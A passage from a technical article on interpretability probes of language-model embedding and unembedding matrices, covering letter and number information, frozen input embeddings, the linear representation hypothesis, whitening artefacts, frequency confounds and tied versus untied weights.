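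This small Llama model's rows do carry information about remainders after division by 7, since the sinusoidal probe recovered the exact value of 996 integers out of 1,000, and the exact value fixes the remainder. But a linear probe with seven classes can only work if the averages of the seven groups differ. That requires a wave that repeats every seven integers, and the rows probably contain almost no such wave. DeepSeek-V3 apparently does have one, since the linear probe scored 84 on it.

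The sinusoidal probe also has blind spots. Štefánik and colleagues fitted theirs to the days of the week and the months, each time training on all but one item and testing on the one left out. It got 6 of 7 days and 11 of 12 months right in every model, always missing Monday and January. When the team reversed the lists, it missed Sunday and December instead. The errors therefore came from the probe's failure on whichever item was in position zero, not from the models' vectors for Monday or January.

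General-purpose tools can mislead in the same way. The tuned lens learns to translate a hidden activation into the model's eventual output scores. Štefánik and colleagues used it on multi-token numbers to recover earlier chunks of a number from the activation at the last chunk. Its accuracy was at most 50%, whereas a sinusoidal probe recovered the immediately preceding chunk 99% of the time. The opposite mistake is to assume that number representations are always circular. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) probed small arithmetic models for the digits of the answer. In one condition, circular probes did not find the digits even though the models performed well.

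Cosine comparisons can be misleading when the average row of the matrix is long. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) examined the input matrices of six released models and found that the average row of GPT-OSS-120B has a length of about 22, roughly a hundred times that of the others. Unless the researcher subtracts this average from each row, it may obscure the differences between tokens.

It therefore makes sense to try several probes before declaring a concept absent from $E$. For an ordered quantity, this means at least a regression, a classifier and a periodic code. A small neural network is another option for any concept. Each probe needs its own control with shuffled rows.

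### Letters inside tokens

In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models how similar pairs of integers were. The answers depended both on the numerical difference and on how many digits one would have to change to turn one integer into the other. The dependence on digits seems odd at first, because a model receives "911" as an index in a table, and nothing in the index reveals its digits. The index for "suit" doesn't reveal its letters either.

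Probes have recovered the letters in tokens from input embeddings since 2021. The best-known result is the F1 score of 93.7 that Kaushal and Mahowald's neural networks reached on GPT-J's input embeddings. But Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, point out that this and the other headline scores are for the letter z alone, and that results across the whole alphabet are lower.

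Sato and Sasano also controlled for token length. Long tokens are more likely to contain any given letter, so a probe can beat chance from length alone. When positive and negative examples were matched for length, accuracy was 84.0% for GPT-J, 75.5% for GPT-2 and 67.1% for BERT, compared with 50% for guessing. Without matching, accuracy was two to four points higher.

In a LessWrong post, two researchers signing as MW and JB asked whether the neural networks were necessary. They trained one linear probe per letter on GPT-J's embeddings and came surprisingly close to Kaushal and Mahowald's scores. To predict a token's first letter, they trained another 26 linear probes and picked the letter whose probe direction had the highest cosine similarity with the token's embedding. This gave the right letter for 98.7% of tokens, compared with 96.7% when they prompted GPT-J for the letter. They seem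 to have scored the probes on the whole vocabulary, including the training tokens, so accuracy on new tokens would be lower.

Hiraoka and Inui's linear classifier in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* failed on the embeddings of four newer models. The two results do not strictly conflict, because the studies used different models, token sets and test procedures. But they show that we would have learned little about GPT-J from one failed linear probe.

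MW and JB then tested whether GPT-J uses the first-letter directions. From each token's row, they subtracted the part that lies along the direction for its first letter (P for " peace"), and then asked the model for that letter. GPT-J still answered correctly for 94.5% of tokens. After the subtraction, the yes-or-no probe for the correct letter always returned no, but comparing all 26 directions still gave the right answer for 74% of tokens, because their altered rows scored zero on the correct letter and below zero on every other.

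Reversing the component, rather than just removing it, raised GPT-J's error rate from 5.5% to 25.2%, and 91% of the wrong answers were other letters of the same token. GPT-J therefore seems to make some use of the directions, but it can't rely only on comparing them, since that method would have failed for 97.5% of tokens.

### How letters get into the table

Kaushal and Mahowald suggested two ways a model could learn which letters its tokens contain. It could use the correlation of letters with grammar and meaning, such as that of a final "s" with plurals. It could also learn that a whole token and a sequence of smaller pieces behave alike, because the tokeniser splits related strings in different ways.

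Sato and Sasano tested such ideas by training small GPT-style models on altered text. Their letter probe reached 66.7% accuracy on normal text. They then replaced each vocabulary item with a fixed random string, which preserves grammar and context but removes the relationship between a word's spelling and its meaning. Accuracy fell to 53.8%.

In another version, they replaced each letter at random every time it occurred, which turned the text into gibberish with no language to learn from. With whole words as tokens, the probe's score dropped to 50%, as expected, but with the usual subword tokeniser it still reached 58.2%.

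This remainder comes from the tokeniser's merge rules. Byte-pair encoding starts from single characters and joins adjacent pairs in a fixed order of priority. If "q" and "u" are the first pair on the list, no token that ends in "q" can come before one that starts with "u" inside a word. A model trained to predict the next token can learn that such sequences never occur, which gives it some information about the characters at the start and end of each token. Sato and Sasano confirmed this with a tokeniser whose rules they had written themselves. The probe scored 62.4% on random letters and 50.1% after they replaced each token with a random one of the same length, which removed the patterns the rules had created.

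This indirect learning leaves gaps in the spelling information that embeddings hold. Hiraoka and Inui's probes predicted the first letter correctly over 80% of the time for three of their four models, but did worse at every later position. Yet Llama-3-8B spelled 94% of the tokens correctly in full when prompted. In the hidden layers, the probes' accuracy rose sharply at around 45% of the model's depth and was almost perfect near the last layer.

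The results for the embeddings and these layers are only partly comparable, because Hiraoka and Inui took each hidden-layer vector at the point where the model was about to write the target letter, with the earlier letters already written. Near the last layer, the probe is therefore largely detecting the model's next output. But the prompt contains the token only as an index, so the layers must still have supplied letters that the probe could not find in the token's embedding row.

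Giving a model the letters directly helps only with some tasks. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) added spelling information to the input vectors, which improved letter counting by 14.8% and finding the letter at a given position by 5.9%. The models still could not reverse a word and usually wrote it forwards. Itzhak and Levy had earlier found that adding spelling barely changed how fast a model learned to predict text.

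### Models with meaningless input vectors

If layers can supply letters that are missing from a row, they might be able to supply everything else too. One way to test this is to train a model whose input embeddings contain no meaning and are frozen so that they can't acquire any.

Bochkov (2025), in *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, built each row of the input embedding matrix from a picture of the token's characters and froze the matrix before training. In a model with half a billion parameters, the training loss fell about as fast as with a normal, trainable matrix. A stricter test replaces the pictures with random noise, because the pictures carry information about spelling and length. The model with random rows also learned, but five to ten times more slowly.

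Bochkov also claims that frozen embeddings improve reasoning, because the half-billion-parameter model with frozen embeddings scored 22.3% on the knowledge test MMLU, while its counterpart with trainable embeddings scored 11.4%. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so they are not evidence about reasoning either way.

*Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (Bochkov, 2026) is a far more convincing follow-up. Each input vector is the token's index in the vocabulary, written as 16 binary digits and repeated 128 times to fill the model's width of 2,048. The models have about 1.7 billion parameters, including a separate, trainable unembedding matrix, and were trained on 100 billion tokens.

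Token indices are not quite arbitrary, because many tokenisers give low indices to common tokens. One variant therefore scrambles the code so that each new digit depends on at least four of the original digits. Another keeps the original digits but scales the vectors to the small size that learned embeddings have at initialisation. The table gives percentage accuracy on three tests: choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag), everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) and predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA).

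| | Guessing | Learned table | Index code | Scrambled code | Rescaled code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25 | 57.8 | 52.4 | 51.4 | 53.3 |
| PIQA | 50 | 72.7 | 70.5 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LAMBADA | near 0 | 47.7 | 42.8 | 42.3 | 44.5 |

The learned table is better on all three, by one to six points. Adding a 25th block to make up for most of the missing parameters did not close the gap. Each column comes from a single training run, so small differences between the codes may be noise. All the models with fixed codes are clearly competent, and they do about as well with the scrambled code as with the plain one.

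These input vectors contain almost nothing a linear probe can use. The 128 copies add no information, so the probe effectively has only 16 weights and an offset to separate garments from all other words by the digits of their indices. It would fail on new words for practically any concept. The model still has to treat "jacket" and "lawsuit" differently to get these scores.

It can do so because the code identifies each token exactly, and a nonlinear layer can turn identity into content. Take a unit in a feed-forward layer that is tuned to one token's code $p$:

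$$g_p(c) = \max\Big(0,\; 1 - \sum_{j=1}^{16} |p_j - c_j|\Big).$$

The sum counts the digits in which the incoming code $c$ differs from $p$. For binary digits, this count is a weighted sum of the entries of $c$ plus a constant, so an ordinary unit can compute it. The unit outputs 1 for its own token and 0 for every other, and its outgoing weights can then add any vector to the residual stream, including one that points in a garment direction. In principle, the layers can therefore rebuild a whole embedding table from codes that only identify the tokens. The real models have 49,152 tokens but only 8,192 units per block, so a single block can't have a separate unit for each token, and tokens must share units in some way.

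The embedding matrices of normally trained models contain a great deal of information about meaning, as the number probes demonstrate, so Bochkov's 2025 paper goes too far in concluding that meaning is not a property of the embedding matrix at all. The frozen models do show that a concept can be missing from $E$, in the sense that no linear probe generalises to new words, and still be available to the model a block or two later. This doesn't require any information from the surrounding text, because a feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. A probe that fails on $E$ and succeeds after the first block may therefore be detecting only a lookup by token identity.

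## What can a probe find in the unembedding matrix?

The unembedding matrix $U$, like $E$, suits word-level labels. Directions among its rows have a definite meaning because, unlike $E$, $U$ has no layers between it and the output.

### Directions as choices between words

Write $z$ for the normalised final vector at some position, $\mathrm{Norm}(h_i^L)$. The softmax divides the exponentials for all tokens by the same sum, which cancels when we compare two tokens $a$ and $b$:

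$$\log\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = U_a\cdot z - U_b\cdot z = (U_a-U_b)\cdot z.$$

After "She filed a", the log-odds of "suit" against "complaint" are the dot product of the final state with the difference between the two words' rows in the unembedding matrix. If the dot product is 2, "suit" is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as "complaint". Anything the two rows have in common cancels in the subtraction, so it doesn't affect these odds.

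Suppose a probe on $U$ has weights $w$ that give every garment word a higher score $w\cdot U_v$ than every other word. Since $w$ has as many entries as the state $z$, we can add $\alpha w$ to $z$, with $\alpha > 0$. By the same equation, the log-odds of $a$ against $b$ then change by $\alpha\, w\cdot(U_a-U_b)$, which is positive whenever $a$ is a garment and $b$ is not. A perfect garment probe on $U$ is therefore also a direction that makes garments more likely as the next word, which a probe on $E$ is not guaranteed to be.

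Still, the layers may never produce final states that differ along $w$. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) work out which parts of the rows affect the predictions. Any component of a row that is orthogonal to all the final states adds nothing to any dot product, yet a probe can decode a concept from it.

The equation holds only for the final state, since earlier activations still pass through more blocks. In Gemma 4, which soft-caps its logits, the equation gives the difference in scores before capping.

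### Changes that leave every prediction the same

If we add the same vector $c$ to every row of $U$, every logit changes by $c\cdot z$, and the softmax cancels the change. The zero point of the row space is therefore arbitrary. We can also multiply every row by an invertible matrix $A$, provided that we multiply the states by the inverse of its transpose:

$$(A\,U_v)\cdot(A^{-\top}z) = U_v\cdot z.$$

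Next-token training depends only on the probabilities, so the training objective alone does not favour one version over another. The final normalisation restricts which states a transformer can produce, so only some choices of $A$ are possible in a real model. With untied weights, for example, we can triple a column of $U$, divide the normalisation's learned factor for that entry by three, and get exactly the same predictions.

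A two-dimensional example shows how large this effect can be. The table gives the rows for two garment words and two legal words, before and after tripling one column.

| | Original | Second column tripled | First column tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| coat | (1, 1) | (1, 3) | (3, 1) |
| scarf | (1, −1) | (1, −3) | (3, −1) |
| court | (−1, 1) | (−1, 3) | (−3, 1) |
| judge | (−1, −1) | (−1, −3) | (−3, −1) |
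| Cosine of coat and scarf | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cosine of coat and court | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

The three versions make identical predictions if the states change to match. "Coat" is close to "scarf" in one version and to "court" in another, but the probe $w=(1,0)$ with a threshold of zero separates garments from legal words in all three. In general, the weights $A^{-\top}w$ give the same scores on the new rows as $w$ gave on the old ones, and the probe's offset can compensate for any shift. These changes therefore preserve linear separability, but they can alter cosines and nearest neighbours.

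This applies to whether a separating probe exists, but training may not find the same one. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) note in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that with a penalty on squared weights, the fit stays the same only under maps that preserve distances. For example, if the first column is divided by ten, the probe needs a weight of 10 instead of 1 on that column, which makes the penalty on that weight a hundred times larger. The probe may then rely on other columns and do worse on new words. Tuning the penalty compensates for rescaling the whole matrix, but not for stretching single directions.

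Whitening the rows solves this problem by subtracting the mean row and multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the rows over the vocabulary. Two versions of $U$ that differ by any $A$ and $c$ then differ only by a rotation or reflection, which a penalised probe can compensate for by rotating or reflecting its weights. However, whitening also magnifies directions in which the rows barely vary, and some of these may be mostly noise.

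### Word pairs and the causal inner product

Whitening is also central to the best-known theory of concept directions in $U$, which Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) set out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They begin with counterfactual pairs, which are words that differ in one respect only, as "king" and "queen" or "actor" and "actress" differ in gender. The concept $W$ has a direction $\gamma_W$ in $U$ if, for every such pair $(y_0, y_1)$,

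$$U_{y_1}-U_{y_0} = \alpha\,\gamma_W, \qquad \alpha>0,$$

where only $\alpha$ may vary between pairs. By the log-odds equation, $\gamma_W\cdot z$ then determines the choice within each pair, so $\gamma_W$ works as a probe on final states. If French text happened to be mostly about men, a probe trained on text could mix up language and gender. A direction computed from word pairs should avoid this.

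Park and his co-authors call two concepts causally separable if each can vary while the other stays fixed, like gender and language in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". They then look for an inner product that makes the directions of all such concepts orthogonal, the causal inner product. Their key assumption is that learning whether a random vocabulary word is French reveals next to nothing about its gender. This narrows the choice to a family with $d$ free numbers, and the simplest setting gives

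$$\langle\gamma,\gamma'\rangle_C = \gamma^\top\Sigma^{-1}\gamma'.$$

This equals the ordinary dot product after whitening. It also links directions among rows to directions among states. Let $\lambda_W=\Sigma^{-1}\gamma_W$ and add it to $z$. The log-odds within a pair that differs in concept $Z$ change by a multiple of

$$\lambda_W\cdot\gamma_Z = \gamma_W^\top\Sigma^{-1}\gamma_Z,$$

which is zero if $W$ and $Z$ are causally separable and positive if they are the same concept. The output-side direction $\gamma_W$ thus measures a concept in the state, and the context-side direction $\lambda_W$ changes it. (The paper calls final states "embeddings", but they have nothing to do with the input embedding matrix.) Linear discriminant analysis, a standard kind of probe, multiplies the difference between two class means by $\Sigma^{-1}$. When we train it on rows of $U$, its weights are therefore a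 context-side direction, whereas the plain difference of means is an output-side one.

Park and colleagues tested the theory on LLaMA-2-7B with 27 concepts, each with between 4 and 63 pairs of single-token words. For each pair, they computed the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked how well it aligned with the difference between the left-out pair's unembedding vectors. The real pairs aligned much better than random pairs for every concept except "thing to part". That exception makes sense, since "bus" and "seats" are related quite differently from other wholes and their parts.

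Most directions were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, except within groups of related concepts such as verb forms and languages. The French-to-Spanish direction also separated the final states of random French and Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the gender direction did not. The French-to-Spanish direction should separate these passages in any model that predicts French words after French text, because the model's final states must give French words higher scores than their Spanish translations. But the result does confirm that the same direction applies to many words.

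One experiment tested control using 15 prompts that LLaMA-2 would continue with "king", such as "Long live the". Adding increasing multiples of the context-side gender direction to the final state raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" but left those of "King" over "king" unchanged. Because only the final state was changed, the effect on the log-odds is the same dot product for every prompt, so the 15 prompts provide no more evidence of it than one. The most likely next word after the change did depend on the prompt. It was "queen" after "Long live the" but "woman" after "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a".

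### Categories and hierarchies

"Garment" and "animal" don't fit this scheme, because no word is just like "dog" except that it isn't an animal. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to such categories. Let $g_v$ be the whitened row for token $v$. A direction $\ell$ for "animal" should make animals more likely without favouring dogs over cats. Adding $\ell$ changes the log-odds of "dog" against "cat" by $\ell\cdot(g_{\text{dog}}-g_{\text{cat}})$, so this change must be zero. All animal words therefore have the same score on $\ell$, and all other words share a lower score, which we can set to zero by moving the origin. In a trained model, the scores should at least cluster around these two values.

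Fixing the scores lets us give the direction a length and compare vectors for different categories. The theory predicts that the vector for "animal" is orthogonal to the difference between "mammal" and "animal", and to the difference between "bird" and "mammal". Otherwise, making animals more likely would also change the relative probability of mammals and birds. The vectors for categories such as mammals, birds, fish and reptiles should form the corners of a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle to more dimensions.

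Park and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They kept the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories that had at least 50 single-token words in Gemma-2B's vocabulary. For each category, they estimated a vector from 70% of the words with a variant of linear discriminant analysis, then scored the other 30%. On a scale where 1 means full membership, the held-out words scored close to 1 for most categories and random words scored close to 0. When the team shuffled the matrix rows among the tokens, the held-out words also fell to about 0. Gemma-2B has tied weights, so its result applies equally to the input matrix, but LLaMA-3-8B, whose weights are not tied, gave similar results.

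These scores are probably somewhat too high, because the word lists include plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, and the split does not keep all forms of a word together. The shuffled control does not correct for this, because shuffling also separates the rows of "dog" and "dogs".

The team also added the vector from "plant" to "animal" to the final state. The log-odds of animal words against plant words rose by 5.1 on average, while those of reptiles against mammals changed by an average of −0.06, as predicted. The standard deviation was 1.2 in both cases, so the odds for a typical pair of a reptile and a mammal still shifted by a factor of two or three. The team had fitted these vectors on all the words, including the ones they scored here.

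The predicted orthogonality between a parent category and the step from parent to child is harder to test, because part of it comes from the way the vectors are estimated. Take a child category with $n$ words and a parent with $N$ words that include them. Give every word a random vector of length one, so that in high dimensions different words are nearly orthogonal, and represent each category by its mean. Then

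$$v_{\text{child}}\cdot v_{\text{parent}} \approx \frac{1}{N} \approx v_{\text{parent}}\cdot v_{\text{parent}},$$

and so $(v_{\text{child}}-v_{\text{parent}})\cdot v_{\text{parent}}\approx 0$, even though the categories are meaningless. The shuffled rows in the experiment did show this orthogonality.

Park and colleagues therefore drew a separate 70% sample of words for each category, so that the child's words were no longer a subset of the parent's. The cosine for shuffled rows moved to about −0.2, while the cosine for real rows stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the rows of related words share a common component, but weaker evidence that hierarchies have a special geometry, because a stable shared component also makes the categories decodable. The orthogonality disappeared when ordinary dot products were used instead of the causal inner product.

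### What whitening produces by itself

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the orthogonality and the simplices are trivial. It applies the original code to cases where the pattern should not occur. Words for joy were orthogonal to the direction for sadness, although one would expect them to lie on its negative side. Five nonsense categories, each of about a hundred unrelated words, formed a simplex just as the animal categories had. The real animal categories also formed a simplex when random numbers replaced the trained matrix.

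Whitening pushes the rows of different tokens towards orthogonality, and random vectors in high dimensions are already nearly orthogonal. The cosine between two random vectors with 2,048 dimensions, the width of Gemma-2B, has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2048}\approx 0.02$. A probe with that many weights can fit any labelling of a few hundred words, so a plot of its training words will separate the categories even if they are arbitrary.

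The joy and sadness example is the least convincing part of the critique. In the theory, the vector for sadness contrasts sad words with all others, so a joyful word should score zero, just as "table" does. But the nonsense categories and the random matrix show that the plots of orthogonality and simplices are not evidence about what a model has learned. The tests on held-out words and the control with separate samples are still evidence, because random rows fail both. We can therefore conclude that many WordNet categories are linearly decodable from $U$, but we can't conclude much about the angles between their vectors.

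*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) explains the hierarchy without exact orthogonality. In both word2vec and the representations of large language models, the leading principal components separate broad branches of WordNet first and finer ones later. On this account, a hierarchy can show up in the vectors simply because words from the same branch appear in similar contexts.

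In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) account for the problem with whitening by focusing on exceptions to orthogonality. They computed directions for all 28 pairs of eight Germanic and Romance languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Directions for pairs with no language in common were mostly close to orthogonal, which may mean little, but the deviations tracked how similar the languages were, and whitening alone does not explain that pattern. For instance, the direction from Italian to Portuguese partly separated French from Spanish text. They also report that the four languages of a family form a simplex, which is unsurprising because any four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in a plane.

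### Concepts that have no row

All these methods need words that are single tokens. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so its unembedding matrix has no row for the word. The French word "est" is a single token, but it shares its row with the first piece of "estuary", which adds noise to any direction computed from that row.

A word pair can also stand for several concepts at once. In *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Nguyen and Leng (2025) point out that "king" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in their first letter and in their rank in a deck of cards. Averaging over many pairs helps only if the other pairs do not share the unwanted difference. Truthfulness poses a more basic problem, they note, because no single token makes "The earth is flat" false. Lee and colleagues also note that word pairs do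 not naturally extend to concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge, for which other researchers have found a feature in a model's activations.

Truthfulness is a property of statements, but each row of $U$ corresponds to a single token, so failing to find truthfulness in $U$ is not evidence about whether a model represents it. Nguyen and Leng instead derive a concept from activations by subtracting those for contrasting prompts, scaling the differences to the same length and adding them up. In one version, they use $U$ only for the scaling, and measure the length of a difference $\delta$ by $\sqrt{\delta^\top\Sigma\,\delta}$. This is the standard deviation, across the vocabulary, of the logit changes that adding $\delta$ to the final state would cause.

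Where a concept does have suitable rows, its direction could be a property of the model's predictions or an accident of one training run. Marconato and colleagues answer this question for models that make exactly the same predictions on every text. If the models have the same width, and their final states and the differences between their rows both span all $d$ dimensions, then their rows differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift. Such a map keeps parallel differences parallel, so if the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" in one model, it is parallel in all of them. If the states or the row differences do not span the space, only the parts that affect the predictions have to match, and some patterns can hold in one model but not in another that makes the same predictions.

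Real models never agree exactly, and the theorem does not determine which properties a given model has, so Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) measured one such property in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*. They trained a linear probe on the final state for a sentence to reproduce the probabilities the model gives to "past", "present" and "future" when asked about the sentence's tense. The divergence between the two distributions was about 0.02 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.23 for Gemma-2-2B, where zero is a perfect match. Even a simple grammatical concept can therefore be close to linear in one model and much less so in another. Rewording the question also changed the results for some relations.

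### Frequency as a false concept

Common tokens need high logits in many contexts, so $U$ must carry information about frequency. Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024) derive its form in *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*. Let $\bar p_v$ be the average probability that the model gives to token $v$ over a large set of texts, and $\bar z$ the average final state. If a token's logit does not vary too much between contexts, the logarithm of the average probability is close to the average of the logarithms, which gives

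$$\log \bar p_v \approx U_v\cdot\bar z - B,$$

where $B$ is roughly the same for all tokens. A single direction, the average final state, therefore orders the whole vocabulary by how often the model expects each token.

The approximation works well in practice, although it seems rough for a word like "suit", which is likely in a few contexts and very unlikely elsewhere. Linear regressions on the rows of $U$ explained 86% to 89% of the variance in $\log\bar p_v$ for GPT-2, GPT2-XL, Pythia-2.8B and GPT-J, while regressions on random vectors explained almost none. The information is also sparse, since only the top principal components and a few of the original columns correlate strongly with average probability.

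Cho and colleagues then edited the rows of ten random tokens, mainly in those columns, to raise or lower their average probability by chosen factors of up to 20. On text from books, GPT-2's probabilities were off target by a factor of about 1.2 on average and GPT2-XL's by about 1.9, compared with 3 if no edit had been made. The edits were bound to work to some extent, because moving a row towards the average state always raises its average logit. The researchers also set more than 30% of the columns to zero, starting with those least related to average probability, without changing the output much. A concept that a probe finds only in these removable columns probably has little influence on the model's output.

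A probe can seem to find a concept when it has only found word frequency, if the labelled words are more or less common than the others. Suppose the log frequencies of garment words and comparison words are normally distributed with the same spread, but the mean for garment words is one standard deviation lower. A probe that uses only the frequency direction then classifies 69% of the words correctly. With a gap of two standard deviations, it classifies 84% correctly. Holding out words and their variants does not solve this problem, because the frequency direction applies to new words as well. Early checkpoints are especially risky, since Cho and colleagues found that $U$ encodes token frequencies before the model's parameters have clearly begun to converge.

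Word pairs have the same weakness. "Always" is rarer than "always", so the average difference between capitalised and lower-case words includes a shift towards rarer tokens. In their LLaMA-2 experiments, Park and colleagues included a direction from common words to rarer synonyms, such as "bad" to "terrible". Under the ordinary dot product, this direction overlapped with many concepts unrelated to frequency. The overlap was much smaller under the causal inner product, probably because whitening shrinks the high-variance components where frequency is concentrated.

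Whitening does not remove the frequency direction, however, so a probe can still use it. A researcher can match the two groups of words on $\log\bar p_v$ from the model's own predictions instead of on corpus counts, or subtract from each row the part that a regression on $\log\bar p_v$ predicts. If the garment probe still works on new words after either step, frequency alone cannot explain its score.

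## Do the input and output matrices hold the same information, and what changes when they are tied?

A model with untied weights learns two vectors for "suit", one in $E$ and one in $U$, which start out as unrelated random numbers. Training adjusts the vector in $E$ to help predict what follows "suit" and the vector in $U$ to help predict "suit" itself.

A concept can matter for one of these jobs and hardly at all for the other. "Want" and "enjoy" come after similar words but take different verb forms after them ("want to leave", "enjoy leaving"). The first sounds of "hour" and "house" affect the word before them ("an hour", "a house") but have little effect on what follows. So we would expect training to put the verb distinction mainly into $E$ and the sound distinction mainly into $U$.

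### What each matrix learns from

Yao and Xu (2025), in *Probability Signature*, derive this difference from gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. Let $r_s$ be the frequency of token $s$, $n_s(v)$ the probability that $v$ comes right after $s$, and $q_s(v)$ the probability that $v$ comes right before it. The leading terms of their equations are

$$\frac{dE_s}{dt} \approx r_s \sum_v n_s(v)\,U_v, \qquad \frac{dU_s}{dt} \approx r_s \sum_v q_s(v)\,E_v.$$

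A token's input row thus moves in the direction of the average output row of the tokens that follow it, and its output row moves in the direction of the average input row of the tokens that precede it. This description leaves out the remaining terms, which include the model's own predictions and most of what the layers do.

Yao and Xu tested the approach on addition problems such as 105 + 12 + 17, where the last two numbers are always between 11 and 20. In the plain version, a larger addend makes larger answers more likely. The input rows for 11 to 20 were soon in numerical order, even in a model that only adds up its input vectors and multiplies the result by $U$. When they chose the problems so that every answer was equally likely for every pair of addends, the order still appeared, but later, and it came from the other numbers in the problem, which now differed between addends.

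In a third version the sums wrapped around, so neither the answers nor the other numbers distinguished one addend from another. The simple model could not learn this task, and its input rows for the addends ended up pointing in nearly the same direction, but its output rows for the answers formed an ordered ring. A model can therefore have numerical order in its output matrix without having it in its input matrix, although this comparison is between answer tokens and addend tokens.

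For ordinary text, they trained small models with the Qwen2.5 architecture on five parts of the Pile, a large text collection. Pairs of tokens with similar followers tended to have similar input rows, and pairs with similar predecessors tended to have similar output rows. This relationship was strongest for very similar pairs. In the mathematics data, for example, "/a", "/b" and "/c" are usually denominators followed by "\*" or ")", and their input rows are close together. The token "/e" never occurs in that data, and its input row is not close to theirs.

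However, interchangeable words share both their followers and their predecessors. Yao and Xu compared input rows only with followers and output rows only with predecessors, so we don't know whether the opposite pairing would have fitted worse. The matrices can also hold information that the leading terms don't describe. For example, GPT-J has untied weights, and its input rows reveal a token's first letter very well, although the first letter seems to matter more for what precedes a word than for what follows it. The theory predicts where the direct pressure from training is strongest, but a probe on the other matrix may still succeed.

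### How similar are two separate matrices?

The simplest comparison is the cosine between a token's input and output rows. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) found that these rows are largely orthogonal in several untied models, as one would expect if the two matrices started from independent random values. Probes could still work equally well on both matrices, since the same information can lie along different directions in each.

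There is also a reason for training to keep a token's input and output rows dissimilar. The residual stream carries the input row directly to the output, where it adds roughly $E_v\cdot U_v$ to the score for repeating the token. A large positive value would favour repetitions such as "suit suit", which are rarely right.

A fairer comparison first fits a map from one matrix to the other. Lopardo and colleagues did this for two pairs of models, each with one tied and one untied model. The first pair is the tied February 2024 and untied July 2024 releases of OLMo-1B, and the second is the tied GPT-Neo-2.7B and the untied Pythia-2.8B. For each pair of matrices, they computed the mean cosine between the two vectors for the same token with no map, after the best rotation, and after the best linear map of any kind.

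| | No map | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OLMo-1B** | | | |
| Untied input to untied output | 0.012 | 0.440 | 0.574 |
| Untied output to tied | 0.014 | 0.669 | 0.719 |
| Untied input to tied | 0.001 | 0.420 | 0.525 |
| **Pythia-2.8B and GPT-Neo-2.7B** | | | |
| Untied input to untied output | −0.001 | 0.456 | 0.518 |
| Untied output to tied | 0.001 | 0.507 | 0.637 |
| Untied input to tied | 0.000 | 0.376 | 0.507 |

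The baseline for the last two columns is above zero, because a map can fit accidental similarities between unrelated vectors. If we fit a linear map between $V$ pairs of random vectors of length $d$ and score it on the same pairs, the mean cosine is about $\sqrt{d/V}$. For OLMo-1B, with 2,048 dimensions and about 50,000 tokens, that is 0.20. The best rotation between random vectors gives about 0.17. The input and output matrices of an untied model are therefore clearly related, but neither is close to a linear transformation of the other.

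In both pairs, the tied matrix is closer to the untied output matrix than to the untied input matrix. Comparing nearest neighbours gives the same ordering, and it also works for Qwen3-4B (tied) and Qwen3-8B (untied), whose vectors have different numbers of dimensions. The tied Qwen3 matrix shares 71% of each token's ten nearest neighbours with the untied output matrix and 37% with the untied input matrix. For OLMo-1B the figures are 73% and 50%.

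For GPT-Neo and Pythia, the gap is only four percentage points (41% to 37%). The closest match in this comparison is between Pythia's own input and output matrices, which share 61% of their neighbours. This may be because they come from the same training run, whereas GPT-Neo is a different model with a partly different vocabulary.

None of the pairs isolates the effect of tying. The two OLMo releases used different versions of their training data, the two Qwen3 models differ in size, and each model was trained only once. These limitations make all comparisons between models less certain, but they don't obviously favour the output matrix over the input matrix of the same untied model. The ordering is therefore fairly convincing, because it holds across three families, but the exact numbers are not.

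### Leftover randomness in the input matrix

Part of the difference between the matrices may be noise left over from their random starting values. In the untied OLMo-1B, the mean cosine between the input rows and their starting values was still 0.87 after 20,000 training steps, compared with 0.56 for the output rows. No map can align the leftover noise in one matrix with unrelated noise in the other, so the noise lowers the alignment score. A probe may still detect a concept despite the noise, because it can learn to ignore directions that don't help.

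The same explanation would fit a result in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025), which compared the cosine similarities between all pairs of the same 20,000 tokens in Llama 3 models of different sizes. These similarities correlated strongly between the models' unembedding matrices, but not between the input matrices of the untied models.

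Leftover randomness from initialization is probably not the whole explanation, because it fades during training. By the end of Pythia-1B's training, the mean cosine with the starting values was 0.32 for input rows and 0.21 for output rows. Individual tokens can differ greatly from these averages, though, since the input row of a very rare token receives few updates at any stage.

The input and output matrices also have much in common. *Kronecker Embeddings* found that the nearest neighbours of "run" in the input matrices of six models, both tied and untied, were mostly variants such as "Run" or "run" with a leading space. These variants have similar text before and after them, so the theory would predict similar rows for them in either matrix.

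### Two gradients for one row

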